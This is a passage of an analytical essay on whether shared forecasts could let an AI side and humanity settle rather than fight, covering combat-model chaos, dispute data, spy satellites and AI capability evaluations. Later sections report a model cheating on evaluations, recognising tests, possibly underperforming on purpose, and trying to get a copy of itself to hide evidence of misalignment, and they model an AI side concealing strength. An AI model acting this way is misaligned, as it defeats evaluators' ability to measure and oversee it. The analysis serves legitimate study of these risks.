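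Vinyard then searched the model much more widely, simulating about ten billion battles. He produced 144 maps of the results, each showing what happened as two of the model's 18 quantities varied, and 78 contained non-monotonic regions. Others had found non-monotonic results in Vector-in-Command, a large US Army model. *Convergence, oscillations, and chaos in a discrete model of combat* (2002), a mathematical analysis, showed that a defender's rule for withdrawing can make a combat model settle down, oscillate or become chaotic. All of this work concerns models, and Dewar and colleagues cautioned that chaos in a model might not reflect chaos on the battlefield.

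The historian Alan Beyerchen argues in *Clausewitz, Nonlinearity and the Unpredictability of War* (1992) that real war is nonlinear, and that the Prussian general Carl von Clausewitz already understood this in the early nineteenth century. In a linear system, effects are proportional to their causes and the whole is the sum of its parts. War is nonlinear because each side reacts to the other and because small accidents can have large effects, which is part of what Clausewitz meant by "friction". Beyerchen refers to the saying about a battle lost for want of a horseshoe nail, and adds that nobody can calculate in advance which nail will matter.

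Clausewitz compared a theory of war to an object suspended between three magnets, which stood for popular hatred, chance and government policy. Beyerchen points out that a pendulum released above three real magnets swings in a long, irregular pattern that nobody can reproduce, even though it obeys Newton's laws. *War Is the Storm* (2022) goes further and puts complexity at the core of Clausewitz's theory. Both are interpretations of Clausewitz's text, so they can't show how quickly errors grow in an actual war.

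Poor predictions can't show that wars are chaotic either. The changing loss rates at Kursk might reflect chaos, or they might reflect terrain and tactics that the basic laws leave out. To test for chaos directly, someone would have to fight the same battle twice from almost the same starting point. Wars are probably chaotic in some respects and orderly in others. Beyerchen notes that both kinds of behavior can exist in one system, and large parts of the RAND model behave as common sense would suggest. AI Impacts' *Chaos in Humans* (2023) similarly argues that human behavior is predictable in some ways and perhaps chaotic in others.

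The winner of a war can also be predictable even when its course isn't. *You can't predict a game of pinball*, a reply to Heninger, objects that his calculation describes a ball bouncing without a player, so it can't show how well someone could play. A good player can use the flippers to correct the ball's path. *Chaos alone is no bar to superintelligence* accepts that chaos limits what a superintelligence could do but denies that it would stop one from outsmarting humanity. Similarly, an AI side that adapted faster than its opponent might be very likely to win a war whose course it couldn't foresee. If the two sides were evenly matched, each would undo the other's corrections, and small accidents would matter more.

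### Chaos, hidden variables and concealment

Beyerchen borrows the mathematician Henri Poincaré's distinction between kinds of chance. Some events seem random because a tiny cause has grown into a large effect, and others because the observer fails to see something. Better sensors, tests or spies can reveal a hidden variable such as the effectiveness of A's units, and one good measurement may be enough. But in a chaotic system, predictions based on any measurement of finite precision eventually fail, and more precise measurements only extend how far ahead one can predict.

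Deliberate concealment is a separate problem, because the side hiding information can respond to attempts to uncover it. If the human side buys better sensors, the AI side can move its forces, plant decoys or build a different weapon. Better data analysis may not help if an opponent controls what the data contain.

Chaos is probably the least harmful of these to bargaining, because it leaves both sides ignorant of the same thing. If a war fell in the striped region of the RAND model, neither side could predict the winner, and both might accept odds close to even. Small secrets would also matter little, because an AI side that knew its own numbers slightly better than the human side did would be hardly any better at predicting the winner. A concealed weapon that made the AI side much stronger would still matter, because it would shift the odds across the whole region.

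### Forecasting with many runs

Optimists have a good reply to the argument from chaos. Weather forecasts are useful even though the atmosphere is also chaotic and nobody can predict the weather in detail more than about two weeks ahead. Forecasters therefore run an ensemble, which is a set of model runs from slightly different starting conditions, all consistent with their measurements. If it rains in 55 of 100 runs, they can forecast a 55% chance of rain, and they adjust the method until such forecasts are well calibrated.

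Machine learning has improved these forecasts. Price and colleagues at Google DeepMind described an ensemble model called GenCast in *Nature* in 2025. It was more accurate than the leading conventional ensemble, from the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts, on 97% of the 1,320 combinations of variable, altitude and lead time they tested. The European Centre put its own machine-learned ensemble into operation in July 2025. These systems produce better forecasts from the same measurements, although the weather is still chaotic.

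A forecast of war could work the same way. Suppose analysts of the battle between 1,000 and 900 units think the effectiveness ratio is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0.76 and 0.87. A wins when the ratio exceeds 0.81, which happens in about 55% of runs. If both sides accept that figure and war would destroy a fifth of the disputed value, they can settle by giving A any share between 0.44 and 0.64.

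Vinyard did something similar with the RAND model, running each battle 1,000 times with randomly varied quantities and recording how often Red won. With well-chosen variations, the stripes were replaced by a smooth map, with a clear region for each side and a band of uncertainty between them. Making the loss rates random helped most, reducing his measure of non-monotonic behavior by a factor of about 10,000 on average. This is encouraging for the optimists because it shows that a model can produce sensible odds even when its individual runs are chaotic.

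But the result depended on which variables Vinyard randomized and by how much. Some choices made the behavior about 100 times worse. The successful choice may also have added too much randomness. By the formula Vinyard gives, the standard deviation of Blue's kill rate is more than twice the rate itself, and Red's is more than four times. If the program used those figures, some of the smoothness may come from noise large enough to hide the underlying battle. Lucas (1997), in *A Study of Non-Monotonicity and Randomness in Combat Models*, had already warned that where analysts add randomness, and how much, can have substantial consequences. The team that found non-monotonic results in Vector-in-Command reported "no obvious way to determine, a priori, which variables to perturb".

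Two opponents can also disagree about which spread to use. Suppose the AI side is A and uses the range from 0.76 to 0.87, which gives it a 55% chance of winning. The human side thinks the ratio lies between 0.70 and 0.85, so it puts the AI side's chance at about 27%. The ranges mostly overlap, and both sides use the same model and the same number of runs. Yet their estimates differ by 28 percentage points, and if war would destroy a fifth of the value, a deal is possible only when the gap is 25 points or less. More runs wouldn't help, since each side would only calculate its own figure more exactly.

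Weather forecasters can resolve such arguments because they compare their forecasts with the actual weather every day, and a spread that is too narrow soon produces a run of confident mistakes. Someone who believed the ratio lay between 0.80 and 0.87 would give A an 86% chance instead of 55%, but a single war could not show which figure was better calibrated.

Past wars offer some data for checking combat models, although none involved an AI side. Exercises and small clashes could provide more if they resembled a full war closely enough. Combat models have a poor record so far. The Dupuy Institute says that none of the models behind the US Defense Department's wargames has proved able to replicate real battles, a weakness modellers call the "base of sand" problem.

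## Data on past disputes: how predictable winners have been

A forecaster can also look at how past disputes ended instead of simulating a war. If countries with more soldiers, factories and money have usually got their way, those figures can help predict who would win the next war, even if nobody can model the fighting. Early-warning systems try to predict something different, which is whether a war will start.

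### Soldiers, steel and machine learning

Political scientists usually measure military strength with an index that goes back to a 1972 study by David Singer, Stuart Bremer and John Stuckey. The index averages a country's shares of the world's military personnel, military spending, iron and steel production, energy consumption, population and urban population. A country's capability ratio is its index divided by the sum of its own index and its opponent's. A country with an index of 0.06 facing an opponent with an index of 0.02 has a ratio of 0.75.

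*Prediction, Proxies, and Power* (Carroll and Kenkel, 2019) found that the ratio predicts the outcomes of militarized interstate disputes barely better than random guessing. These disputes include threats and shows of force between states as well as actual fighting. A ratio of 0.75 therefore does not mean a 75% chance of winning.

Kenkel and Carroll then used machine learning to build a better measure from the same data, the Dispute Outcome Expectations score. According to the notes to their replication data, they first filled gaps in the data by multiple imputation, which means making several copies of the dataset, each with different plausible values in the gaps. They then trained a combination of models on these copies to predict how disputes would end. Researchers need only the two countries' statistics to calculate the score, so they can do so even for countries that have never had a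 dispute. It is therefore a conditional forecast, like p in the bargaining model.

Carroll and Kenkel report that their score is an order of magnitude better than the capability ratio at predicting outcomes. This may sound more impressive than it is, because the ratio was so close to useless. Suppose that guessing produced 400 mistakes in 1,000 disputes. A measure that avoided 4 of them would be barely better than guessing, and one that avoided 40 would be ten times better, but it would still make 360 mistakes. (These numbers only illustrate the arithmetic.)

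A flexible model can also fit the disputes it was trained on without capturing any pattern that holds for new ones. Carroll and Kenkel replaced the ratio with their own score in 18 other studies that had used it to account for power. The studies' models usually fitted better with the score, including on data not used to fit them.

The improvement came from better use of the same figures, which is a reason for optimism about AI forecasting. The capability ratio gives its six components equal weight in every period, although steel production probably mattered more to military strength in 1914 than in 2000. The choice of formula can also change which side looks stronger. The textbook chapter *The Balance of Power and War* describes a measure by Anders, Fariss and Markowitz (2020) that subtracts from a country's GDP the minimum needed to keep its population alive. Suppose one country has 100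 million people who each produce $1,000 a year, another has 10 million who each produce $8,000, and subsistence takes $700 per person. The first country has the larger economy, at $100 billion to $80 billion, but after subsistence it has $30 billion left and the second has $73 billion.

However, a machine that predicts winners better than the capability ratio does wouldn't necessarily predict them better than a government. Governments have spies, military staffs and knowledge of their own plans, and they don't estimate their chances from measures such as steel production and population alone.

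The score also measures something slightly different from the chance of winning a war. According to another textbook chapter, *Uncertainty*, no more than about a quarter of new disputes became wars in any decade, and the share was often much smaller. A country that backs down from a confrontation may expect to lose a war, or it may simply care less about the issue, so dispute outcomes depend on resolve as well as strength. In *Heterogeneity in the Militarized Interstate Disputes (MIDs), 1816-2001*, Gibler and Little find that the records also mix two kinds of entry, and that this biases most analyses of conflict. Some entries are military actions by one state against another, while others are there only because a government protested about another state's treatment of its private citizens.

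Carroll and Kenkel also used their score to repeat a 2008 study of power and bargaining by William Reed and colleagues. Contrary to the original conclusions, they found that conflict was always most likely when the state with the fewest benefits had most of the power, as the bargaining model predicts. Suppose an AI side has only a tenth of the disputed value but a 0.7 chance of winning a war that would destroy a fifth of it. The AI side can expect 0.56 of the original value from war, so it will fight unless it is given at least that much. With an accurate forecast, both sides would know how large the mismatch was, but the human side would still have to agree to give up nearly half of the total.

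### How armies fight

National statistics don't measure how well an army uses its troops and equipment. Stephen Biddle argued in *Military Power* (2004) that this skill matters more than numbers or technology, and that armies survive modern firepower by dispersing, using cover and coordinating movement with supporting fire. If he is right, a forecaster needs to know how an army will perform in combat, which is hard to learn before it has fought.

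Other researchers have studied how politics and geography affect who wins. *Place Over Politics* (Sutton, 2018) examined the role of power, strategy, terrain and regime type in the outcomes of wars between states from 1816 to 2003. In *Democracies at War* (2002), Dan Reiter and Allan Stam argued that democracies tend to win their wars, partly because their soldiers fight better and their elected leaders avoid starting wars they might lose.

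Elected leaders' caution makes the record harder to use. If democracies start only the wars they expect to win, their win rate overstates how well they would do in wars they didn't choose. A forecaster who relied on that rate might badly overestimate the chances of a democracy that came under surprise attack.

### Why past wars are a biased test

The same problem affects judging a forecaster on past wars. When both sides can see who would win, they have good reason to settle, so the wars that happen will tend to be those whose winners were hard to predict.

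Looking only at disputes that led to war can make a forecaster seem less accurate than it would be across all disputes. Suppose there are 100 disputes. In 80 of them one side is much stronger, and a forecaster would name the winner correctly 95% of the time if they led to war. The other 20 are close, and the forecaster would be right 60% of the time. If all 100 led to war, the forecaster would get 88 right. But suppose the two sides settle 76 of the lopsided disputes and 10 of the close ones. That leaves 14 wars, and the forecaster would get about 10 of them right on average, or 70%.

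Gartzke (1999), in *War Is in the Error Term*, argues more radically that the difference between a crisis that becomes a war and one that doesn't must come from things the participants couldn't see. In his analogy, if each poker player always held the same cards, the players would soon learn who had which hand and would have little reason to bet. Two governments will likewise build whatever they both know about their strength into the terms of a deal, and what they don't know can't influence their decisions. Statisticians call the part of an outcome that their model can't explain the error term, and Gartzke thinks war belongs there. He compares this to share prices, which are hard to predict because investors have already taken the available information into account.

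Gartzke adapts Fearon's $100 example, in which each side has an even chance of winning. War still costs side A $20, but it costs side B between $0 and $50, and only B knows how much. A demands a share of the $100, and B either accepts or fights. He calculated that A would demand $75 and B would fight half the time, so predicting war would be like predicting a coin toss.

*Testing War in the Error Term* (Coletta and Gartzke 2003) corrected this mistake. A also has to consider its own losses from war, which makes it more careful. Demanding $75 is worth $52.50 to A on average, while demanding $65 is worth $54.50. If A demands $65, B fights only when war would cost it less than $15, which happens 30% of the time. This risk also depends on A's costs. If war cost A $40, A would demand only $55 and the risk of war would be 10%. Researchers who can't measure these costs don't know how many crises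 should end in war if the theory is right, so even a large sample of crises may not show whether it is.

Gartzke's main point still holds after the correction. A forecaster who knows only what A knows can give each such crisis a 30% chance of ending in war. That forecast is well calibrated, but it has no resolution because it doesn't distinguish the crises that will end in war from those that won't. A forecaster who knew B's costs could predict which crises would end in war, but if A knew those costs too, none of them would.

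Gartzke's argument about whether war starts also has implications for forecasts of who would win. In the earlier example, the human side makes a single offer to an AI side whose chance of winning is 0.3 if it is weak and 0.6 if it is strong. Suppose there is a 40% chance that it is strong. A forecaster who knows only this will give the AI side a 42% chance of winning (0.6 × 0.3 + 0.4 × 0.6). The human side makes the low offer, which a weak AI side accepts and a strong one rejects by fighting. The AI side therefore wins 60% of the wars that happen. Someone who checked the forecast against those wars would think it had underestimated the AI side by 18 points, although 42% was correct across all disputes.

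A model trained only on past wars would have the opposite fault. It would give the AI side a 60% chance of winning, which is correct once war has broken out but too high before anyone has made an offer, because it leaves out the weak AI sides that would settle. A human side that used this estimate to set terms would offer a weak opponent too much. Data on disputes, such as Carroll and Kenkel's, reduce this problem because they include confrontations that ended without war. They don't remove it, since states also choose which disputes to start.

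Gartzke's assumption that governments' beliefs are correct on average, with errors in both directions, is open to question. He quotes Fearon's remark that academics can predict outcomes better than leaders only if leaders have significant cognitive biases. An AI forecaster could outperform leaders without any secret information if they are overconfident, as Blainey thought, but would otherwise need to know something they don't.

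Gartzke also plays down commitment problems. He asks why a war that began because neither side could trust the other's promises would ever stop, since fighting doesn't make promises more reliable. He concludes that such wars would have to last until one side was physically unable to fight, and that governments would go to great lengths to avoid them. Powell thinks commitment problems explain much more. If he is right, the winners of many past wars may have been easy to predict. In Goldstein's two-round example, the human side attacks when both sides know it has an 80% chance of winning.

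Success at predicting past wars would be mixed evidence that forecasting can prevent war. If a forecaster named the winners very accurately, using only information that both sides had at the time, that would show the forecaster's skill. But it would also show that those wars happened even though both sides could have known who would win.

### Spy satellites and serious disputes

Nobody has been able to test whether giving rival governments an excellent forecaster would prevent wars. The introduction of reconnaissance satellites may be the closest thing to such a test, because it suddenly made it much easier for countries to see each other's forces.

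*Spying from Space* (Early and Gartzke 2021) studied which pairs of countries had militarized disputes with high casualties from 1950 to 2010. These disputes were significantly less likely if either the potential attacker or the potential target had reconnaissance satellites, and the effect was especially strong when both did. In an article for the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, Early and Gartzke say the result holds after accounting for national power, distance, alliances and existing rivalries.

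They think the main reason is that satellites make surprise attacks harder. An attacker has to gather troops and vehicles, and knows its opponent can watch. The opponent can then prepare, and has less reason to strike first out of fear. This mostly reduces the advantage of striking first, which is a separate problem from disagreement about who would win. The United States and the Soviet Union also used satellites to verify arms-control agreements, which helps with commitment problems. The finding supports the idea that openness can prevent wars, but it is weaker evidence that agreement about p can.

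Early and Gartzke also distinguish satellites from ordinary spies. A spy's discovery, such as a flaw in an enemy's software, loses its value once revealed, so a government is tempted to save it for an attack. But everyone knows about satellites, and it is hard to hide from them. Advantages that are obvious and hard to undo tend to lead to concessions. By this reasoning, a forecast based on information that both sides can see would be more likely to keep the peace than one based on hacked secrets, even if the second forecast were more accurate.

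The pattern has other possible explanations. The first two countries with reconnaissance satellites, the United States and the Soviet Union, also had nuclear weapons, which give opponents a separate reason to avoid a serious fight. A measure of national power based on steel and population wouldn't capture this. Countries that can afford satellites may also have stable governments or powerful friends that make war less likely. And satellites may deter attacks by helping the defender fight, whether or not the two sides agree about anything. Governments didn't receive satellites at random, so statistical controls can make these explanations less likely but can't exclude them.

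While Russia was massing forces on Ukraine's border before its 2022 invasion, Early and Gartzke wrote about the buildup for Good Authority, a political science website. They argued that Russia had lost the chance of surprise and would need a large, expensive and risky invasion to win, which might make Putin hesitate. They also warned that satellites show what a country is doing but not why. One war can't overturn a statistical pattern across six decades, but Russia invaded even though its buildup was about as visible as a military buildup can be. In a later article, Gartzke and Early wrote that Ukrainian soldiers already knew where Russia was preparing to strike. By then the information was helping Ukraine fight, and perhaps also discouraging future attackers.

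*Spying from Space* also explains why studies of this kind are rare. Researchers have struggled to find any systematic link between new technology and war, and Early and Gartzke think this is partly because governments adjust their deals when the balance of power changes. If AI forecasts affected the terms of settlements more than the number of wars, data on wars might show little of their effect.

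### No base rate for an AI–human war

Forecasters normally start with a base rate, which is how often something has happened in similar cases. AI systems and humanity have never fought a war, so there is no base rate for who would win one. Even a first war would provide little information. Laplace's rule of succession is a standard way to estimate a probability from very few cases. If AI won the first war, the rule would raise the estimated chance of an AI victory in the next one from 50% to only 67%.

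Forecasters would have to borrow a base rate from another kind of conflict, and they could reasonably disagree about which kind. An AI side might resemble a rising great power, a rebel movement inside existing states, or a small invading force with much better technology. Suppose the AI side compares itself to a great power and puts its chance of winning at 0.5, while the human side compares it to a rebel movement and puts that chance at 0.2. If war would destroy a fifth of the disputed value, this 30-point gap is enough to rule out a deal. No one could tell from historical data which comparison was right.

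Some of these regularities could also hold between AIs and humans, because they depend more on incentives than on what the two sides are made of. If an AI side and a human side could both see who would win, they would have the same reason to settle that two states would have. The disputes that did lead to war would again be a biased sample. The combination that Carroll and Kenkel found most dangerous, a powerful side with few benefits, could easily arise if an AI side became strong while it still had no property or legal rights.

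These measurements would transfer badly to an AI–human conflict. Of the six components of the capability index, energy consumption might help measure an AI side's strength, since computing needs electricity, but population and steel production would help very little. Yearly statistics are useful for countries because their population and industry change slowly, but an AI side might be able to copy itself in days. A machine-learning model trained on the old figures would have no examples of AI–human conflict to learn from, but it could still produce a precise-looking number.

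Other findings depend on territory, armies and governments. Distance and terrain matter less if the fighting takes place on computer networks. Reiter and Stam's argument relies on leaders who fear losing elections and soldiers who choose how hard to fight. Satellite photographs of a data centre can't show which programs are running inside or what those programs would do in a war.

The human side would also differ from the states in the data, because humanity has no single government. Its strength would depend on which countries fought and how well they worked together. Kenkel and Kristopher Ramsay studied the strength of coalitions in ordinary wars in *The Effective Power of Military Coalitions* (2025), but their coalitions consist of states, while each side in an AI–human war might include both humans and AI systems.

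## Capability tests: what is unknown about the AI side

Steel output gives a rough idea of what a country could do in a war. To get similar information about an AI side, a forecaster would have to test AI systems directly, as companies, governments and independent researchers already do. Goldstein doubts that such tests can supply p, because he sees no obvious way to convert a percentage of multiple-choice questions answered correctly into a percentage chance of victory. He also expects the fighting to be unfamiliar and mostly digital. AI systems are opaque, often do surprising things in new settings, and will make decisions much faster than humans. Results from 2025 and 2026 support some of these doubts better than others.

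### What a time horizon measures

The best-known alternative to multiple-choice tests comes from METR, a non-profit research group that evaluates AI systems. METR pays skilled professionals to complete tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and records how long they take. It then runs an AI system on the same tasks and fits a curve relating the system's success rate to the time humans needed. The system's 50% time horizon is the human completion time at which the curve predicts a 50% success rate.

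A two-hour horizon therefore describes the difficulty of the tasks a system can do. It doesn't mean the system works for two hours or can do everything a person can do in two hours. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* likens the human times to those of a new hire or freelancer, because the people METR pays don't know the project in advance.

*Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) reports that horizons grew from about 4 minutes for GPT-4, released in March 2023, to about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026. But the confidence interval for Opus 4.6 runs from 5 to 66 hours, and David Rein of METR called the measurement "extremely noisy."

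The noise comes partly from a shortage of hard tasks. To put an upper limit on a system's ability, METR needs tasks that the system fails. Only 31 of the 228 tasks in the suite that METR (2026) introduced in January take humans eight hours or more, and METR now calls the suite's measurements above 16 hours unreliable.

The human times are uncertain too. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalyses METR's data and finds that the horizons would shift by a factor of 2.3 in either direction if the people METR timed were systematically faster or slower than others by about as much as individuals typically differ. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. METR's data therefore show how fast AI systems are improving much better than they show how capable any one system is, but a forecaster of war needs to know both.

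### Three estimates for one model

In June 2026, METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and couldn't produce a horizon it was willing to stand behind. The model cheated at a higher detected rate than any public model METR had evaluated with the same basic setup. In one task it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. In another it packed exploits into its intermediate submissions to learn about the hidden tests that METR would use to check its work. The estimate depends almost entirely on how METR scores these attempts:

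| Treatment of cheating attempts | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures (METR's usual method) | about 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard them | about 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | over 270 hours | not given |

METR considers none of these a robust measurement. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it* compares the result to a bathroom scale that shows 130 pounds for a barefoot person and more than 3,000 for the same person in boots.

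Going from 11.3 to 270 hours takes about 4.6 doublings, or a year and a half at the recent rate of roughly one doubling every four months.

Using any of these numbers to forecast a war requires converting it into p, the AI side's chance of winning, and there is no established way to do that. Suppose, for illustration, that each doubling of the horizon adds 5 percentage points to p. If both sides had the same test results, but the human side relied on the lowest estimate and the AI side on the highest, they would disagree about p by 23 points. They could still settle if war would destroy a fifth of the disputed value, because a settlement is then possible with a disagreement of up to 25 points, but not if war would destroy only a tenth. If each doubling added 10 points, they would disagree by 46 points and could settle only if war would destroy about a third of the value or more.

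It isn't obvious whether a forecast of war should count cheating on capability tests as failure. METR has good reason to do so when measuring whether a model can do software work. But finding and exploiting flaws in someone else's system would be a large part of a war over computer networks. On the other hand, a model that steals the answer to a 20-hour task has shown that it can break into that test, not that it can do 20 hours of work. The lowest estimate probably leaves out some militarily useful skill, and the highest may include skill the model doesn't have.

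METR narrowed the range by using the long-term trend and other benchmark scores that OpenAI shared, and concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol was not significantly beyond the state of the art in software and research tasks. The uncertainty about the model was therefore smaller than the original range suggests. But some of this evidence came from the model's developer, and in a dispute the corresponding evidence might come from the opponent.

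### Tests without an enemy

Even an exact time horizon would measure performance under conditions quite unlike war. Witkin's *Against the METR graph* cites limits that METR acknowledged when it introduced the measure. None of the original tasks involved other autonomous agents, very few had penalties for mistakes, and few required careful use of a limited resource. METR thought competing with other agents would probably make tasks harder. An attacker in a war faces an opponent who reacts, and one clumsy attempt may reveal the whole plan.

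The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) runs tests that come closer to the digital fighting Goldstein has in mind. Its cyber ranges are simulated company networks that a model attacks through a long series of steps. According to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, published in May 2026, a version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview completed a 32-step range in 6 of 10 attempts and a second range, which no model had solved before, in 3 of 10. The networks were small and undefended, and the model started with access to them. AISI says its evidence doesn't show how these abilities would carry over to real, defended systems.

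The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* mentions several high-profile hacking incidents by autonomous AI agents in 2026, which provide some evidence from outside the laboratory. Defenders can study these attacks, which slightly weakens Goldstein's point about unfamiliar combat. But neither side was fighting a war, in which defenders would have disconnected their networks and put staff on alert.

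Test results also vary with the kind of work. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports how often its coding agents complete research tasks on their own. Their success rate on tasks that would take a person two to four hours rose from 23% in March to 46% in October. When tasks were grouped by type, the agents succeeded at 79% of those that involved monitoring training runs but only 25% of those that involved writing the code that runs finished models. Because success rates can differ this much between related jobs at one company, a forecaster can't safely use a software engineering score to predict how well an AI would handle logistics, deception or the operation of weapons.

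Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that benchmarks exaggerate what AI systems can do in real work. He calculates that models succeed 80% of the time on tasks of about 16 minutes inside OpenAI and about 9 minutes inside Google. Horizons extrapolated from benchmark scores are 33 and 41 times as long, respectively. His calculations include his own adjustments to OpenAI's data. Part of the difference also comes from whose work is timed, since an expert who already knows a project may work up to ten times faster than the outsiders METR pays. Still, a factor of 33 is about five doublings, slightly more than the whole spread for GPT-5.6 Sol.

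Speed is one of the easier things to measure, because testers can time it. Goldstein suggests that AI systems may make decisions in nanoseconds, but METR finds that agents are typically several times faster than humans on the tasks they complete, which is a large but comprehensible advantage. The time horizon does not include speed, so a forecaster would have to account for it separately, along with the number of copies the AI side could run at once.

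### Strength that changes between tests

AISI also measures time horizons for cybersecurity tasks, using a stricter 80% success rate. In November 2025 it estimated that these horizons were doubling every 8 months, and by February 2026 it had revised that to 4.7 months. Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then substantially exceeded both trends, and AISI said it couldn't tell whether these results were an isolated jump or the start of a faster trend.

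Over two years, a doubling time of 8 months multiplies the horizon by 8, and one of 4.7 months multiplies it by about 34. With the invented rate of 5 points per doubling, the AI side's chance of winning would rise by 15 points in the slower case and by almost 26 in the faster one. In Powell's model with endless rounds, a patient human side attacks if it expects a lasting rise of more than 25 points and war would destroy a fifth of the value. Two estimates that AISI made three months apart could therefore give opposite answers about whether to start a preventive war. (AISI says its fitted curve is neither a forecast nor a law, so this is a use it doesn't recommend.)

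AISI's tests were nearly too easy to measure Mythos Preview's full ability. The longest task takes a human 12 hours, and only six tasks take eight hours or more. Mythos Preview completed all six every time, even though AISI limited each attempt to 2.5 million tokens, the small units of text that a model reads and writes. Without the limit, success rates were so high that AISI couldn't calculate a horizon. On the cyber ranges, AISI allowed up to 100 million tokens and thought performance would probably keep improving beyond that. An AI side's strength therefore depends partly on how much computing power it decides to use, which can't be determined by testing the model alone.

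A model's capabilities can also change without any public announcement. An earlier version of Mythos Preview that AISI tested did not solve the second range, but a newer version completed both.

METR has since added much longer and more open-ended tasks to its own suite. Even so, its November 2026 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues), reports that the capabilities relevant to AI research are getting harder to measure.

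### When a test result may be deliberate

A model that recognises a test can behave differently during it. METR observed "substantial situational awareness and reasoning about the evaluation environment" in GPT-5.6 Sol, although it doesn't say how often. Recognising a test doesn't prove that a model held back, and GPT-5.6 Sol plainly tried hard to score well, including by cheating. But a model with a reason to look weak would need the same awareness to know when to fail.

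METR's *Progress Report* (2025) describes using an AI system to review the reasoning that GPT-5 wrote out while working. The review helped METR conclude that GPT-5 was unlikely to be underperforming on purpose, and also revealed many cases of cheating. This partly answers Goldstein's worry about opaque systems, since testers can sometimes see a model's intentions in its written reasoning even if they can't decipher its inner workings.

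The method works only as long as models write down what they are really doing. METR found it reassuring that GPT-5.6 Sol misbehaved so openly, because this suggested that testers would also notice worse behavior. It said it could become more worried if future models showed much less bad behavior, since they might have learned to avoid detection. OpenAI had reported incidents in which GPT-5.6 Sol tried to get another copy of itself to conceal evidence of misalignment. METR added that an ordinary test before release can't settle the matter, because doing so would require deep access to the developer's internal systems.

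The risk of deliberate failure makes a low score much less informative. Suppose the human side thinks an AI side is equally likely to be weak or strong. A strong side that tries to pass a test succeeds 90% of the time, and a weak one succeeds 10% of the time. If AI sides always try, a failed test lowers the chance that the AI side is strong from 50% to 10%. But if half of strong AI sides would recognise the test and fail on purpose, a failed test lowers that chance only to 38%.

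In the earlier single-offer example, a strong AI side fights rather than accept a low offer, and the human side makes the low offer in both cases. If the human side ignores the possibility of deliberate failure, it believes the risk of war is 10% when it is really 38%. Cheating makes high scores less reliable in a similar way. If weak systems could cheat their way to a pass 40% of the time, and strong ones always tried to pass, a pass would leave a 31% chance that the AI side was weak.

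### How well forecasters have predicted AI progress

Testers can only measure existing systems, so forecasting a future war also requires forecasting AI progress. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament on long-term risks with 169 people. Some were experts in the relevant fields, and others were superforecasters, people chosen for their long records of unusually accurate forecasts. By mid-2025, 38 of the shorter-term questions had answers. The two groups had done about equally well overall, and much better than educated members of the public, but both had underestimated AI progress.

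The pattern has continued. Astral Codex Ten, a blog that reports conversations with people at the institute, says that top human and AI forecasters have underestimated AI every year. Its latest example is from the summer of 2026, when they gave only a 5% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Problem that year. (These are famous mathematical problems, each with a million-dollar prize.)

Specialists have made similar mistakes. In a November 2026 report on how much AI was speeding up AI development at Anthropic, METR estimated that the company was improving its models at about twice its earlier rate, with a plausible range from 1.3 to 3 times. According to thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, METR's own team hadn't expected a substantial acceleration, and researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times.

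Some forecasters reply that these errors may all come from one mistake. Even well-calibrated forecasters are sometimes wrong, and AI capabilities tend to rise together. Suppose a forecaster gives a 10% chance to each of five AI milestones and all five happen. If the forecaster is well calibrated, the chance of this is 1 in 100,000 when the milestones are independent, but 1 in 10 when they all depend on the same pace of progress. A long list of failures is then weak evidence against the forecaster, and the next few years might bring errors in the other direction.

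This is a fair defence of the forecasters, but it doesn't much help someone who needs to know p. Forecasters can usually hope that some of their errors will cancel out. But the AI side's skills at hacking, planning and building weapons would all depend on the same pace of progress, so an error about that pace would make every estimate wrong in the same direction.

Others at the institute think that base rates may mislead forecasters on questions about AI. People who reason from one big idea usually do worse than those who start from base rates, but on AI, those with a big idea about scaling have so far done better. Telling an AI forecaster to assume rapid progress doesn't fix this, because the forecaster raises its estimates on every question about AI without working out what the assumption implies.

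Forecasts have also been too high on some measures. By Naam's calculation, the 2025 scenario *AI 2027* overestimated the length of real-world tasks that AI could do in late 2026 by more than a factor of 100. Some forecasters can underestimate AI's test scores while others overestimate its ability to do practical work. Which error would matter in a war depends on whether fighting is more like taking those tests or doing practical work.

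As in the two-round example, a human side that underestimates AI progress has less reason to attack early, but it may later offer too little to a stronger AI side.

### What an AI side may know about itself

Optimists can answer that humans don't need to measure an AI's abilities, because the AI may know them better than any tester does. Goldstein partly agrees. He says that an AI system with situational awareness knows its own capabilities, and he cites a 2024 study as evidence that language models already have a significant degree of this awareness.

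METR's data show how much forecasts could improve if the forecaster knew which tasks an AI can do. GPT-5 has a time horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that take a human between 90 minutes and 3 hours, it always succeeds on about a third, always fails on about a third, and has mixed results on the rest. A forecaster who knew only how long these tasks take would give each attempt about a 50% chance and get a Brier score of 0.25. Suppose GPT-5 succeeds half the time on the mixed tasks. A forecaster who could tell the three groups apart would give 100%, 0% or 50% and score about 0.08. A direct way to find out whether a model can tell them apart for its own attempts is to ask for its chance of success before each one and score the answers.

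Indirect evidence gives some reason to doubt that an AI could predict its own capabilities well. As part of METR's November update, models tried to design new tests of AI capabilities, but METR's staff considered none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). AI forecasters, like human ones, have also underestimated AI progress. These results suggest that being an AI doesn't by itself give a system much insight into AI, though they don't show that a model can't predict its own success on a particular task. A model that has only worked with 2.5 million tokens may also have no better idea than its testers of what it could do with 100 million. And p also depends on the human side's defences, which the AI side would have to estimate from outside.

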